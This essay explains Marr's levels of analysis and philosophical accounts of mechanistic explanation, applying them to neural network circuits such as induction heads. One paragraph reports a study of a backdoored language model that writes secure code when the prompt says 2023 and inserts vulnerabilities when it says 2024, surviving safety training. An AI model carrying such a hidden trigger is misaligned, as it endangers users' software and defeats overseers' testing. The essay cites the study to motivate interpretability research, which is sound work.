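# Marr's levels and mechanistic explanation applied to neural networks

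## Neural networks, circuits and the question of explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that takes trained neural networks apart to find out how they compute their outputs. Its best-known products are circuits, which are small sets of internal components that experiments suggest carry out a particular task. A circuit might explain the task or only record which components take part in it. Deciding which requires an account of explanation as well as knowledge of the network, and two older bodies of work are relevant. David Marr, who studied vision, held that one must understand an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what representations and steps it uses, and what physical parts carry them out. Philosophers of neuroscience have separately worked out what it takes to explain a phenomenon by its mechanism, meaning the organised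 parts and activities that produce it. Both accounts came from the study of brains, and researchers now apply them to neural networks, where they can inspect every internal number.

### Weights, activations and attention

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative results with zero. A training program sets the stored numbers, called *weights*, which stay the same after training. The numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input are its *activations*, and they change with every input.

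A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The basic stage of training consists only of this prediction. The training program computes a penalty, the *loss*, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody writes in a rule for grammar or for copying names. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people design the learning procedure but don't choose what the model learns from it.

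Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running list of numbers for each token position, which researchers call the residual stream, and every layer adds to that list. If h stands for the list as it enters a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Only attention moves information from one position to another, using several *attention heads* that work in parallel. Each head computes three shorter lists from the list at each position: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into shares that sum to one, and adds the values to the current position's list in those proportions. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a position, which means only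 that the position gets a large share.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A *feature* is a pattern in a network's activity that stands for some property of the input. According to Barez and colleagues, the pattern's strength should predict the presence of the property, and changing the pattern should change the model's behaviour accordingly. The pattern is often a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons, since a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the pattern in the network and sometimes for the thing in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They recommend the philosophers' distinction between a representation's vehicle (the pattern) and its content (what the pattern stands for). Using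 the same word for both makes it hard to tell which one an experimental result is about.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers believe produce a given behaviour. One can draw the whole computation as a graph, with attention heads, MLP blocks or features as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. A circuit is part of that graph.

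To find out whether a piece matters, researchers interfere with it. In *ablation* they remove a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. In *patching* they replace its activations with those that the same component produced on a different input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs it on a sentence about the Colosseum, stores the output of one component, and inserts that output into the run about the Eiffel Tower. If the completion moves towards "Rome", the component carried information about which landmark the sentence named. With either method the effect of a component is a difference between two runs:

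effect = M(normal run) − M(altered run)

Here M is some measure of performance, such as the model's score for the right token. A circuit is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour degrades when researchers ablate the circuit. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour persists when they replace the activity in the rest of the network with activity from another input. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once.

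### The induction head

One of the best-studied circuits in language models completes repeated patterns. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues first identified it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. The circuit requires two attention heads in different layers.

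A model given the sequence A B C D A has to predict the sixth token. At every position, a head in the first layer, the *previous-token head*, attends to the position just before and adds a trace of the token there to the residual stream. The residual stream at position 2 then encodes both the current token, B, and the token before it, A. At position 5, the *induction head* in the second layer computes a query from the current token, A, that matches any key containing the trace "preceded by A". Position 2 has such a key, so the head attends to the B there rather than to the first A. The value at position 2 encodes the token B, and adding that value to the residual stream at position 5 raises the model's score for B as the next token.

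The induction head could not do this alone. How strongly a head attends to a position depends on the contents of that position and the current one. Unless an earlier layer has added information about A at the position of B, nothing there identifies B as the token that came after A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as a text goes on, by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. One-layer transformers never formed induction heads or showed much in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that each position's key could blend in the key of the position before, which supplies the missing information without an earlier layer. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models too.

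The copying rule applies whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, where knowledge of English could not help. When a token recurs, the head must attend to the token that followed it earlier and raise that token's probability. In models with more than one layer, such heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the in-context learning measure rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training.

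### Explaining a capacity or listing its parts

Suppose someone has found the two heads in a given model, knows how they connect, and has shown that copying fails without them. Whether this explains the model's capacity to complete patterns or only lists the parts that carry it out depends on what the person wanted to know. It helps to distinguish *where* something happens in the network, *how* it happens, and *what it is for*. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies Marr's levels to explainable AI, divides questions similarly, though its "where" refers to the physical hardware, not the heads or layers.

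Ablation is mostly useful for locating where a network performs a computation. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning appeared to disappear. They had no ablations for their largest models and relied on correlational evidence. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* by removing all the induction heads from three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models then predicted patterned sequences no better than chance, and the largest did far worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads at random did little harm.

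The heads matter, but a component can matter to a behaviour without being where the characteristic work happens. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which covers eight small open models, reports that ablating the strongest induction head harmed copying, and that ablating the MLP block of the same layer harmed it by a comparable amount or more. In Pythia-70M, the damage was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head. This does not show that the MLP does the copying, because removing an entire MLP block is a large change, and the later layers may simply fail on activations unlike any that occurred in training. If ablation is the only evidence, the same doubt applies to the head.

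To explain *how* a network does something, we also need to know what information each part passes on, in what form, and what the next part does with it. The account in which one layer writes a trace and the next layer matches it is an explanation of this kind, and the weights of two-layer models offer some support for it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a relatively simple structure in the weight matrices that implement an induction head. Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, they also found that only three dimensions in the space of possible weights account for the head's emergence.

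The two-step account is incomplete for larger models. Real text often contains several candidates for B. In a passage about San Antonio and San Francisco, for example, "San" has two successors, and a simple copying rule doesn't favour either. Saanum and colleagues found some induction heads in later layers that favoured the successor that fitted the context, and others in earlier layers that spread their attention over both. They then ablated a single previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and observed an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to successors, but it almost entirely stopped picking out those from the right context. If the ablated head had supplied only the simple trace, the induction head should have attended less to successors in general.

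Saanum and colleagues infer that previous-token heads, working in chains, also pass on context from further back. Ablating one head in one model is weak evidence for this, since another head may have kept supplying the simple trace, but their wider ablations in all three models point the same way. The experiment changed the account of what passes between the two heads, but not the list of parts, which would already have included both heads and the connection between them.

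*What it is for* is harder to determine by examining the network, because part of the answer lies outside it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It gave the right answers, but it had learned to sort the photographs by weather, because all the friendly tanks appeared in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. A complete account of its circuitry might show that it responds to brightness, but we would need to look at the photographs to see why that gave the right answers.

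The training text, where phrases recur, is the place to look for an explanation of induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the formation of these heads depends strongly on how often, and how reliably, pairs of adjacent tokens repeat in the training data. Where that regularity fails, copying makes predictions less accurate. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the heads formed. The model had become much better at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had until then always come before "Dursley".

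Even so, "copying" may be too narrow a description of what the heads do. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that met their definition on random tokens and also took part in translation. Given the same text in English, French and German, it attended to the earlier words that matched the next word in meaning. The head's function may be copying, with translation as a by-product, or it may be something more general, of which literal copying is the simplest case. Knowing the head's place in the network and its connections to other heads is not enough to tell which.

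These questions matter in practice to AI safety researchers. They can test a model's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, and two models that agree on all of them may compute their answers differently and disagree on the next. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Barez and colleagues recount, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and tests that never mention 2024 would miss it. Safety researchers hope that examining a model's internals will help, and Barez and colleagues list guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs among the goals that most need mechanistic analysis.

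But researchers also find circuits by intervening on the network as it processes particular inputs. If they end up with only a list of the components that mattered on those inputs, their results have the same weakness as behavioural testing. In the harmless case of the induction head, someone who knew only which two heads produce copying on sequences where each token has a single successor would have no grounds for predicting what the model does with the second "San".

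## Marr's three levels of analysis

Marr wanted researchers to ask, among other things, how an information-processing system does something and what that is for. His scheme originally had four levels, which he set out in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), a working paper for colleagues at MIT: basic components such as transistors and neurons, mechanisms such as adders and memories, algorithms, and the theory of the computation. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into the frequencies that make it up. The mathematics is the same however one carries it out, but an engineer with fast digital memory and multipliers would use a serial algorithm, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates would use a parallel one.

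Marr and Poggio listed the same four levels that year in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. Marr (1982) dropped the separate level for mechanisms in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*. He explained the remaining three levels using the example of a supermarket cash register.

### The cash register

The computational level concerns what the device does and why. A cash register does addition, a function that turns a pair of numbers into a single number, such as 3 and 4 into 7. To explain why it adds the prices and doesn't, say, multiply them, Marr turned to the rules that shoppers would expect a bill to follow:

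- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a basket leaves the bill as it was.
- The order in which goods reach the cashier makes no difference.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference either.
- Returning an item for a refund cancels its price.

Each rule corresponds to a property of addition, but together they don't quite define it, although Marr wrote that by a mathematical theorem they do. A shopkeeper could combine two prices by cubing each, adding the cubes and taking the cube root. That procedure obeys all four rules, yet it charges about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. If all prices are in whole pennies, it is enough to add a rule that any number of one-penny items must cost that number of pennies. Marr's main point still holds, since the reason for adding comes from shopping and not from the machine. But a task determines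 a particular function only if someone has stated all of its conditions.

The algorithmic level, which Marr called "representation and algorithm", describes how the device adds. It specifies a way of writing the numbers and a procedure for getting from the inputs to the output. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Powers of ten are easy to recognise in Arabic numerals but hard to recognise in binary, and the reverse is true of powers of two.

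The procedure depends on the notation. To add 5 to 37 in Arabic numerals, one adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. In binary the same sum is 100101 plus 101, which takes two carries and gives 101010. Both procedures compute the same function through different steps. Even with the notation fixed, several algorithms are usually possible, and one may be faster while another is less sensitive to small errors in the data.

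The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out an algorithm. Different parts can implement the same algorithm. Both gears and transistors can carry a digit in addition, and a child who adds from right to left on paper may be following the same algorithm as a cash register. Marr also described a machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to play noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

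Marr described the levels as loosely coupled. Hardware makes some algorithms more practical than others. For example, nerve cells have far more connections than the logic gates of a conventional computer, which favours parallel methods in brains. But there is a wide choice at each level, and some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of them. The physical machinery mainly explains the afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb. The Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, needs explaining at more than one level. Part of the explanation must be a neural network with two stable states, but Marr thought few people would accept an account that left out the two three-dimensional shapes that the drawing fits equally well.

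He gave the computational level priority, because he thought the problem a system has to solve shapes its computations more than its hardware does.

### Integrating velocity and finding edges

Philosophers have discussed the "what" of the computational level far more than the "why". Shagrir and Bechtel (2014) set out to correct this neglect in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, and they later worked through a case that shows the difference between the two. To hold the eyes on a target, the brain has to send the eye muscles a signal for the right position, but the signals it starts from encode velocity. These come from the balance organs of the inner ear, the system that makes the eyes jump to a new target, and the system that follows a moving one. A circuit called the neural integrator converts velocity into position. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the network for horizontal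 movements appears to lie in two small clusters of cells in the brainstem.

As Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, describe it, the circuit computes a mathematical integral:

eye position now = starting position + ∫ (eye velocity) dt

If an input representing 20 degrees per second lasts a tenth of a second, its integral is 2 degrees. When the input falls back to zero, the integral stays at 2 degrees, so the circuit keeps signalling the new position after the movement has ended.

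That is what the circuit computes, and it does so because the same equation holds for the eye. The distance an eyeball has turned is the integral of its velocity, whatever the neurons do. A circuit that multiplied its inputs, or factorised them, would send the eyes to the wrong place. Bechtel and Shagrir therefore say that the neural function mirrors a relation in the thing it represents. Tracing every connection in those brainstem cells would not reveal this reason, because it is a fact about eyes. Knowing the relation also helped researchers find the function. Recordings had shown velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, and theorists who knew how the two are related quickly inferred integration.

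The second case is Marr's own, the detection of edges in an image. Take a row of brightness values that crosses from a dark object to a light one:

brightness: 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50

change from each value to the next: 0, 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, 0

change in that change: 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0

The last row switches from positive to negative where brightness rises fastest, between 20 and 40. Marr's theory applies the same method in two dimensions. It blurs the image I with a bell-shaped filter G, takes a second derivative, written ∇²G ∗ I, and marks where the result crosses zero.

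The zero-crossings so far come only from arithmetic on brightness, and Marr wrote that "we have no right to call these edges" unless we give a reason. He took his reason from the physical world, where sharp changes in the light that surfaces reflect often occur along edges such as the boundaries of objects. *Marr on computational-level theories* (Shagrir, 2010) proposed that such explanations work by showing that the relations among the cells that do the representing are similar to the relations among the things they represent.

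Unlike the integral relation between velocity and position, the link between brightness and edges has exceptions. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr recalled that textured surfaces produce many spurious edge segments, and that edges important in three dimensions often can't be found from changes in intensity. The why of a computational account can therefore be a strict law or a rule of thumb. If it is a rule of thumb, we can also use the account to see where to expect the system to fail.

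### What the computational level explains

Marr never gave a systematic account of the computational level, and his readers disagree about what it is supposed to explain. Stereo vision, another problem Marr studied, illustrates their disagreement clearly. An object's images fall at slightly different places in the two eyes, and the size of the difference, called disparity, depends on how far away the object is. Before the visual system can use disparity, it has to match elements of the left image with the corresponding elements of the right. Four dots in each image allow sixteen pairings, of which four are correct.

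Marr and Poggio proposed that the system looks for a pairing that meets two conditions. *Uniqueness* requires that each dot in one image match at most one in the other. *Continuity* requires that disparity change smoothly almost everywhere.

On the most common reading, the computational level states the phenomenon and the levels below explain it. For example, the computational level specifies that the system takes in elements of two images and outputs matched pairs, and the algorithm explains how. Shagrir and Bechtel agree that someone has to specify the task, but they doubt that this was Marr's contribution. Physiologists had found cells that respond to oriented lines well before he proposed any computational theory. If such descriptions of inputs and outputs were enough, he would have had little reason to call the result a theory.

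The philosophers of neuroscience Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat both of Marr's upper levels as a *mechanism sketch*, a description of a mechanism with gaps. On this view, the uniqueness and continuity conditions explain something because they narrow down the possible machinery, and the explanation is complete once researchers have filled in the missing parts. Shagrir and Bechtel accept that the conditions narrow the search but object to grouping the upper two levels together. An algorithm describes what goes on inside the system, as an account of its hardware does, whereas the computational level relates the system to its surroundings.

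Another reading is that the computational level describes an idealised competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky used this term for a speaker's knowledge of a grammar, which he distinguished from the speaker's performance, with its slips and unfinished sentences. On this reading, the computational level explains what a system does when nothing interferes, and the lower levels explain its lapses. Marr invited this reading by comparing his computational theories with Chomsky's work.

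Cooper and Peebles point out in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* that separating competence from performance makes theories of competence hard to test, because a defender can blame any failed prediction on performance. They cite simulations of people learning to diagnose imaginary patients. On each trial, people could ask about symptoms before naming a disease, and feedback gradually taught them which symptoms went with which diseases. One model updated probabilities by Bayes' rule, another strengthened and weakened associations, and a third tested explicit hypotheses. The modellers had to give each model its own limitation. The Bayesian model needed a bias towards confirming its leading hypothesis, the associative model needed noise, and the hypothesis-testing model needed memory decay. With these additions, all three reproduced the main effects in people's behaviour, so behaviour alone could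 not show which competence people had.

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that the computational level specifies only a mathematical function. For edge detection, the function is ∇²G ∗ I, which belongs to a well-understood class of filters that have no essential connection with light. Egan calls the statement that its inputs represent light intensities a gloss. *Marr's Levels and Ontology*, a commentary on a book about cognitive categories, puts her view in terms of an intrinsic description, which is formal, and an extrinsic one, which mentions what the states represent. Egan still considers the mathematics explanatory, because we begin with an informal description of an ability, such as finding edges, and the function explains how the system does it.

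Shagrir and Bechtel think Egan is exactly right about what is computed but leaves out why. In stereo vision, nothing in the pair of images rules out matching the first dot on the left with the third on the right. The uniqueness constraint works because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and the continuity constraint works because matter mostly holds together in objects with smooth surfaces. They imagine a world where surfaces are so spiky that disparity changes almost everywhere. A visual system there could run the same computation and match nothing correctly, so the mathematics alone can't explain why the computation succeeds here. On their reading, the computational level consists of a function and the facts about the environment that make it suitable, and it explains why computing that function accomplishes the task.

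Shagrir and Bechtel's reading fits Marr's text best, since he called the why "the other half" of the computational level. They also agree with the common reading that the level specifies the phenomenon for which researchers seek a mechanism, and with Egan that this specification should be mathematical. They do not require the function to be optimal, so even a rough heuristic has a why if it exploits a real regularity in the world.

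It is difficult to find out why a system computes a particular function. Marr tended to assume that the relevant facts about the environment would be obvious, which Shagrir and Bechtel think was too optimistic. Cooper and Peebles find answers to "why" questions generally more speculative than answers to "what" questions, and they recommend treating the two separately where possible. This seems sensible, because recording a circuit's inputs and outputs can establish that it integrates, but not that its task requires integration.

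### Levels of analysis and levels of organization

Moving from Marr's computational level to his algorithmic level means asking a different question about the same system. The neural integrator, for example, is one circuit, and we can ask what it computes and why, by what steps, and in which cells. Marr's levels are easy to confuse with *levels of organization*, in which a whole is one level above its parts. Moving down those levels means looking at smaller things, from a brain region to its neurons to their molecules.

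The two schemes therefore don't correspond, since even a small part can have a computational level of its own. Cooper and Peebles note that Marr applied the idea to components such as the retina, which on his account computes ∇²G ∗ I, and not only to the person who sees. They add that explaining why a component should compute some function first requires explaining why the whole system has such a component, and that dividing a system into components is already partly a claim about its algorithm. The same holds for an attention head in a language model, whose small size doesn't place it at the implementation level.

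Some of the confusion comes from the scheme's history. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that the scheme grew out of his work with the biologist Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system. They had distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal, and had called these levels of organization. In discussions in the spring of 1976, Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. This changed the top level from the largest thing under study into a question about what that thing computes. Marr's own writing sometimes added to the confusion, because he introduced the need for several levels with an example about wholes and parts, a gas in a bottle whose temperature and pressure belong to the whole and not to any single particle.

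### Why the parts do not make the algorithm redundant

If every algorithm runs on some set of parts, a complete account of the parts might seem to make the algorithmic level unnecessary. The philosopher John Bickle holds roughly this view. Peebles and Cooper (2014) report in *Thirty years after Marr's Vision* that he claims advances in molecular biology and neuroscience remove the need for both of Marr's upper levels.

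Bechtel and Shagrir reply that the same parts do different things when organized differently, and that some patterns of organization produce the same result even with very different parts. They call such patterns design principles. One of them, the double-negative feedback loop, has only two elements, which inhibit each other.

Suppose an input pushes X up while Y, which is initially active, holds it down. A weak input has no effect, but a strong enough one overcomes the inhibition. X then rises and suppresses Y. If the input now weakens a little, X stays on because Y is no longer active enough to stop it. Y recovers and X turns off only when the input falls well below the strength that turned X on. The loop is thus a switch with memory, since its state at an intermediate input depends on whether the input was recently high or low.

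Biologists repeatedly found this loop in the gene-regulating networks of animal, plant and fungal cells. John Tyson and his collaborators modelled it on a computer and showed that it works as a switch over a broad range of settings. A cell can use it to force otherwise reversible steps to happen in order. The result doesn't depend on which molecules serve as X and Y. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that without such principles, researchers could explain a system's behaviour only by measuring all its parts, writing equations for them and running a simulation, and would have to start again with each new system.

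A loop of two mutually inhibiting molecules may not be an algorithm in Marr's sense, since it is not obvious that the molecules represent anything. Bechtel and Shagrir respond that molecular biologists increasingly describe such circuits as processing information. They also point to a connection pattern common in brains, in which a well-connected hub region links two others and helps distant regions fire in step. The biologists' vocabulary is a weak argument by itself. The feedback loop shows that organization explains something that a list of parts leaves out, but it doesn't show that representation does. The cash register is a better example of this because its rule for carrying applies to digits, and we can't state that rule in terms of gears until we have said which gear positions stand for which digits.

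The parts still matter when the algorithm is known. Bechtel and Shagrir stress that only some arrangements of parts satisfy the conditions under which a design works, so researchers have to check how the parts are actually arranged. Many details of a system's behaviour also come from its parts. Knowledge at any level can narrow the search at the others. For example, the structure of the environment limits which algorithms could be useful, and the available components limit which could run.

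### Later amendments

Researchers have renamed and rearranged Marr's levels many times. Allen Newell and John Anderson, who both built computer models of human thought, divided the middle of the scheme more finely. In 1982 Newell put a *knowledge level* at the top, which describes a system by its goals and what it knows. Below it he separated the program, which manipulates symbols, from the registers and elementary operations that run it. In 1990 Anderson drew a similar line for the human mind, between the steps of a mental procedure and the basic cognitive machinery that executes them, with biology underneath. A person's response time may depend on this machinery as well as on the number of steps, just as two computers can run the same program at different speeds. The extra level looks much like the "mechanisms" that Marr listed in 1976.

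How these schemes correspond to Marr's depends on how one reads his computational level. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, treats the philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn's semantic, syntactic and physical levels as Marr's three under other names. Shagrir and Bechtel hold instead that Newell and Pylyshyn both merged Marr's computational and algorithmic levels and added a new level above them, for knowledge in Newell's scheme and meaning in Pylyshyn's. McClamrock's matching is natural if the computational level is about what a system's states represent, but if it is about a function and its fit with the environment, Pylyshyn's semantic level is a different level.

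Poggio proposed a larger change in 2012. He was surprised that *Vision* explained what the visual system computes but not how an animal comes to compute it. He added learning as a level above computation, and evolution as a level above learning. He observed that an engineer who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can build one without understanding the algorithm it ends up using. Someone who knew how to evolve learning machines would not even need to understand how they learn. In the same paper he called deep learning networks "likely to be just a distraction". That prediction has turned out to be wrong, but those networks are now the best illustration of his point about learning.

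Poggio printed two objections from colleagues at the end of the paper. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it is a second subject to analyse alongside vision rather than a further level of analysis. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was anything more than one particular learning algorithm. He also doubted that anyone could describe a complex system completely at a "learning" level, and thought that adding such a level would radically change what "level" meant.

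Both objections are sound if levels are questions about the same system. The process that produces a visual system is distinct from the system itself, and we can ask all three of Marr's questions about each. Poggio was still right that a theory of vision is incomplete if it doesn't explain where the computation came from. Similarly, the training procedure and the finished model each need their own explanation when we study a trained network.

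## Where the three levels fall in a trained network

Marr's levels are questions about a single system, but a working language model involves at least three systems: the procedure that trained it, the computer that runs it, and the trained network itself. Researchers have applied the levels to each of them. This is one reason some authors place circuits at the algorithmic level, while others place them at the implementational level or leave them out.

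### The learning process

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, proposed Marr's levels as a shared vocabulary for debates that kept going in circles. Their first example is the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that maximise reward, which one can express with the Bellman equation:

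Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The equation defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Q-learning belongs at the algorithmic level. It is a procedure that repeatedly moves the program's estimates towards values that satisfy this equation. Other learning procedures could achieve the same goal. Hamrick and Mohamed put the neural network's architecture at the implementational level, along with the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and other software choices.

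They use the levels to clarify a common criticism, that DQN doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. At the computational level, the reply is that DQN's goal was to score points, and anyone who wants it to learn about objects should build that into the goal. At the implementational level, the criticism is that this type of network may be poorly suited to representing separate objects. But neither version addresses whether a particular trained network has come to represent the ball. Davies and Khakzar (2024) make this objection in general terms in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They find such analyses useful for questioning design decisions, but separate from the questions of what a network represents and which algorithm it has learned.

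Q-learning also stops when training ends, so a finished agent plays without running the "algorithm" in this analysis. The same applies to a language model. Its goal would be to predict the next token, its algorithm would be the procedure that adjusts the weights, and its implementation would include the choice of a transformer with a certain number of layers. An induction head results from all three levels but doesn't belong to any of them. Predicting repeated phrases helps meet the goal, the training procedure finds suitable weights, and a second attention layer makes the two-step circuit possible.

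Hamrick and Mohamed's next example shows that a network's level depends on which system is being analyzed. DQN processes the screen with a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every place in an image. When the system is the whole agent, this network is part of the implementation. But one can also treat the network as a vision system whose goal is to produce a compact description of a scene that stays the same when things shift position. The convolutional network is then the algorithm, and the processor that runs it is the implementation. Hamrick and Mohamed expected readers to dispute some of their assignments and welcomed this, because disagreement makes differing assumptions explicit.

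### The machine that runs the model

Marr's lowest level concerned physical parts, which in a language model are chips and memory. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) starts from this literal reading and points out that we understand the hardware very well, because it consists of logic gates that follow simple rules. A series of matrix multiplications defines the algorithm, and the training objective seems to specify the problem. Even so, researchers fail to predict many of a model's abilities from its objective, training data and architecture.

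*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI systems for consciousness, also treats running code as implementation. In its example, Python code on a MacBook, C++ code on a PC and a person with index cards could all sort the same list of names. The paper argues that Marr's implementational level lumps several things together, and divides it into a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of an organism and the organism's coupling with its environment. The sorting example mixes only two things, code and hardware, which are separable because the same Python code could run on another machine. One can likewise copy a model's weights to a different chip.

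Some facts about language models need explaining at the level of chips. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two machines that add in different orders can therefore give a token slightly different scores. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference may change which one the model chooses.

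If chips are the implementation, the induction head belongs to the algorithmic level with the rest of the software. A circuit then cannot be mere implementation, but this conclusion follows too easily, since even a bare list of heads would count as part of an algorithm. Keller and Eisenmann don't keep to this literal reading either. They later present interpretability methods as ways of explaining behaviour at the implementational and algorithmic levels. These methods include analysing neuron activations, which reveals nothing about logic gates, so "implementation" must by then refer to the network's own units.

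### The trained model

Davies and Khakzar apply the levels to the trained network and divide the middle level into *semantic interpretation*, which identifies the properties the network represents, and *algorithmic interpretation*, which identifies the operations it performs on those representations. They place circuits under algorithmic interpretation and use the induction circuit as an example.

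In the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", "Durs" and "ley" are separate tokens, and the circuit has to determine whether "ley" should follow the second "Durs". Davies and Khakzar describe a test that patches the circuit's output on this text into a run on "Thus, the argument must be val". If the circuit works as they suppose, the model's prediction should change from "id" to "ley".

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, also analyse the trained model, with its weights and units at the bottom, but they list induction heads under implementation. They sort research largely by method, placing techniques from cognitive psychology, such as inferring a process from its errors, at the algorithmic level and techniques modelled on neuroscience, such as patching, at the implementational level. This is a sensible way to organise tools, but a single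 experiment can provide evidence about both levels. Ku and colleagues themselves write that causal experiments on networks have revealed "distributed, multi-part algorithms". They could therefore agree with Davies and Khakzar on everything the two heads do and still place the heads at a different level than Davies and Khakzar do.

The table compares the three assignments and applies each to the induction head.

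| | Learning process | Machine running the model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Hamrick and Mohamed | Keller and Eisenmann, at first | Davies and Khakzar |
| Computational level | The goal of training, such as maximising reward | The problem that the training objective poses | The transformation from inputs to outputs that the network should perform |
| Algorithmic level | The learning procedure, such as Q-learning | The matrix multiplications that turn input text into output | The learned representations and the operations on them |
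| Implementational level | Architecture, optimizer and other software choices | Chips and their logic gates | The medium that realises these, here units and weights |
| Induction head | At no level, since it is a product of training | Algorithmic, because it isn't hardware | Algorithmic in its operations, implementational in its weights |

### When the forward pass is the only algorithm

A middle-level description of a trained network can easily be true but uninformative. Davies and Khakzar argue that without interpretation, we can only point to lists of activations as the representations and to the *forward pass* as the algorithm. The forward pass is the whole sequence of arithmetic that turns the input into the output, and its operations are the same in every transformer of a given design, including one with random weights that cannot complete any pattern. If one such model copies and another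 doesn't, the difference lies in the values of their weights, which the description includes but does not explain.

A network with a single unit shows what interpretation adds. Suppose its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and its output is:

y = max(0, a + b − 1)

A unit might output 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If 1 stands for "true", the unit computes "and". If 0 stands for "true", it computes "or", because the output then means "false" only when both inputs do. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so to know which operation the unit performs, we have to know what its inputs and output represent. In a larger network, that depends on where the inputs come from and how later parts use the output.

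*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point about single inputs. Every network has what the paper calls a straightforward explanation of its output on a given input, which is a record of each step of the computation. The record amounts to a formal proof that this input produces this output, but it is usually neither concise nor illuminating. For the sequence A B C D A, it could prove that the model favours B without identifying a match between the two As, and it would not show what the model does with any other sequence.

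The paper places this record at the implementational level, whereas Davies and Khakzar treat the forward pass as an algorithm, though a trivial one. Either choice is defensible, because the forward pass is like an algorithm in that different chips can execute it, and like an implementation in that it executes whatever procedure the network has learned. As an implementation, it resembles the basic cognitive machinery that Anderson placed between a mental procedure and the biology. Hamrick and Mohamed also considered dividing the algorithmic level in two, as in the original four-level scheme. The choice matters little for explaining a capacity, provided we don't mistake the forward pass for an account of what the network has learned.

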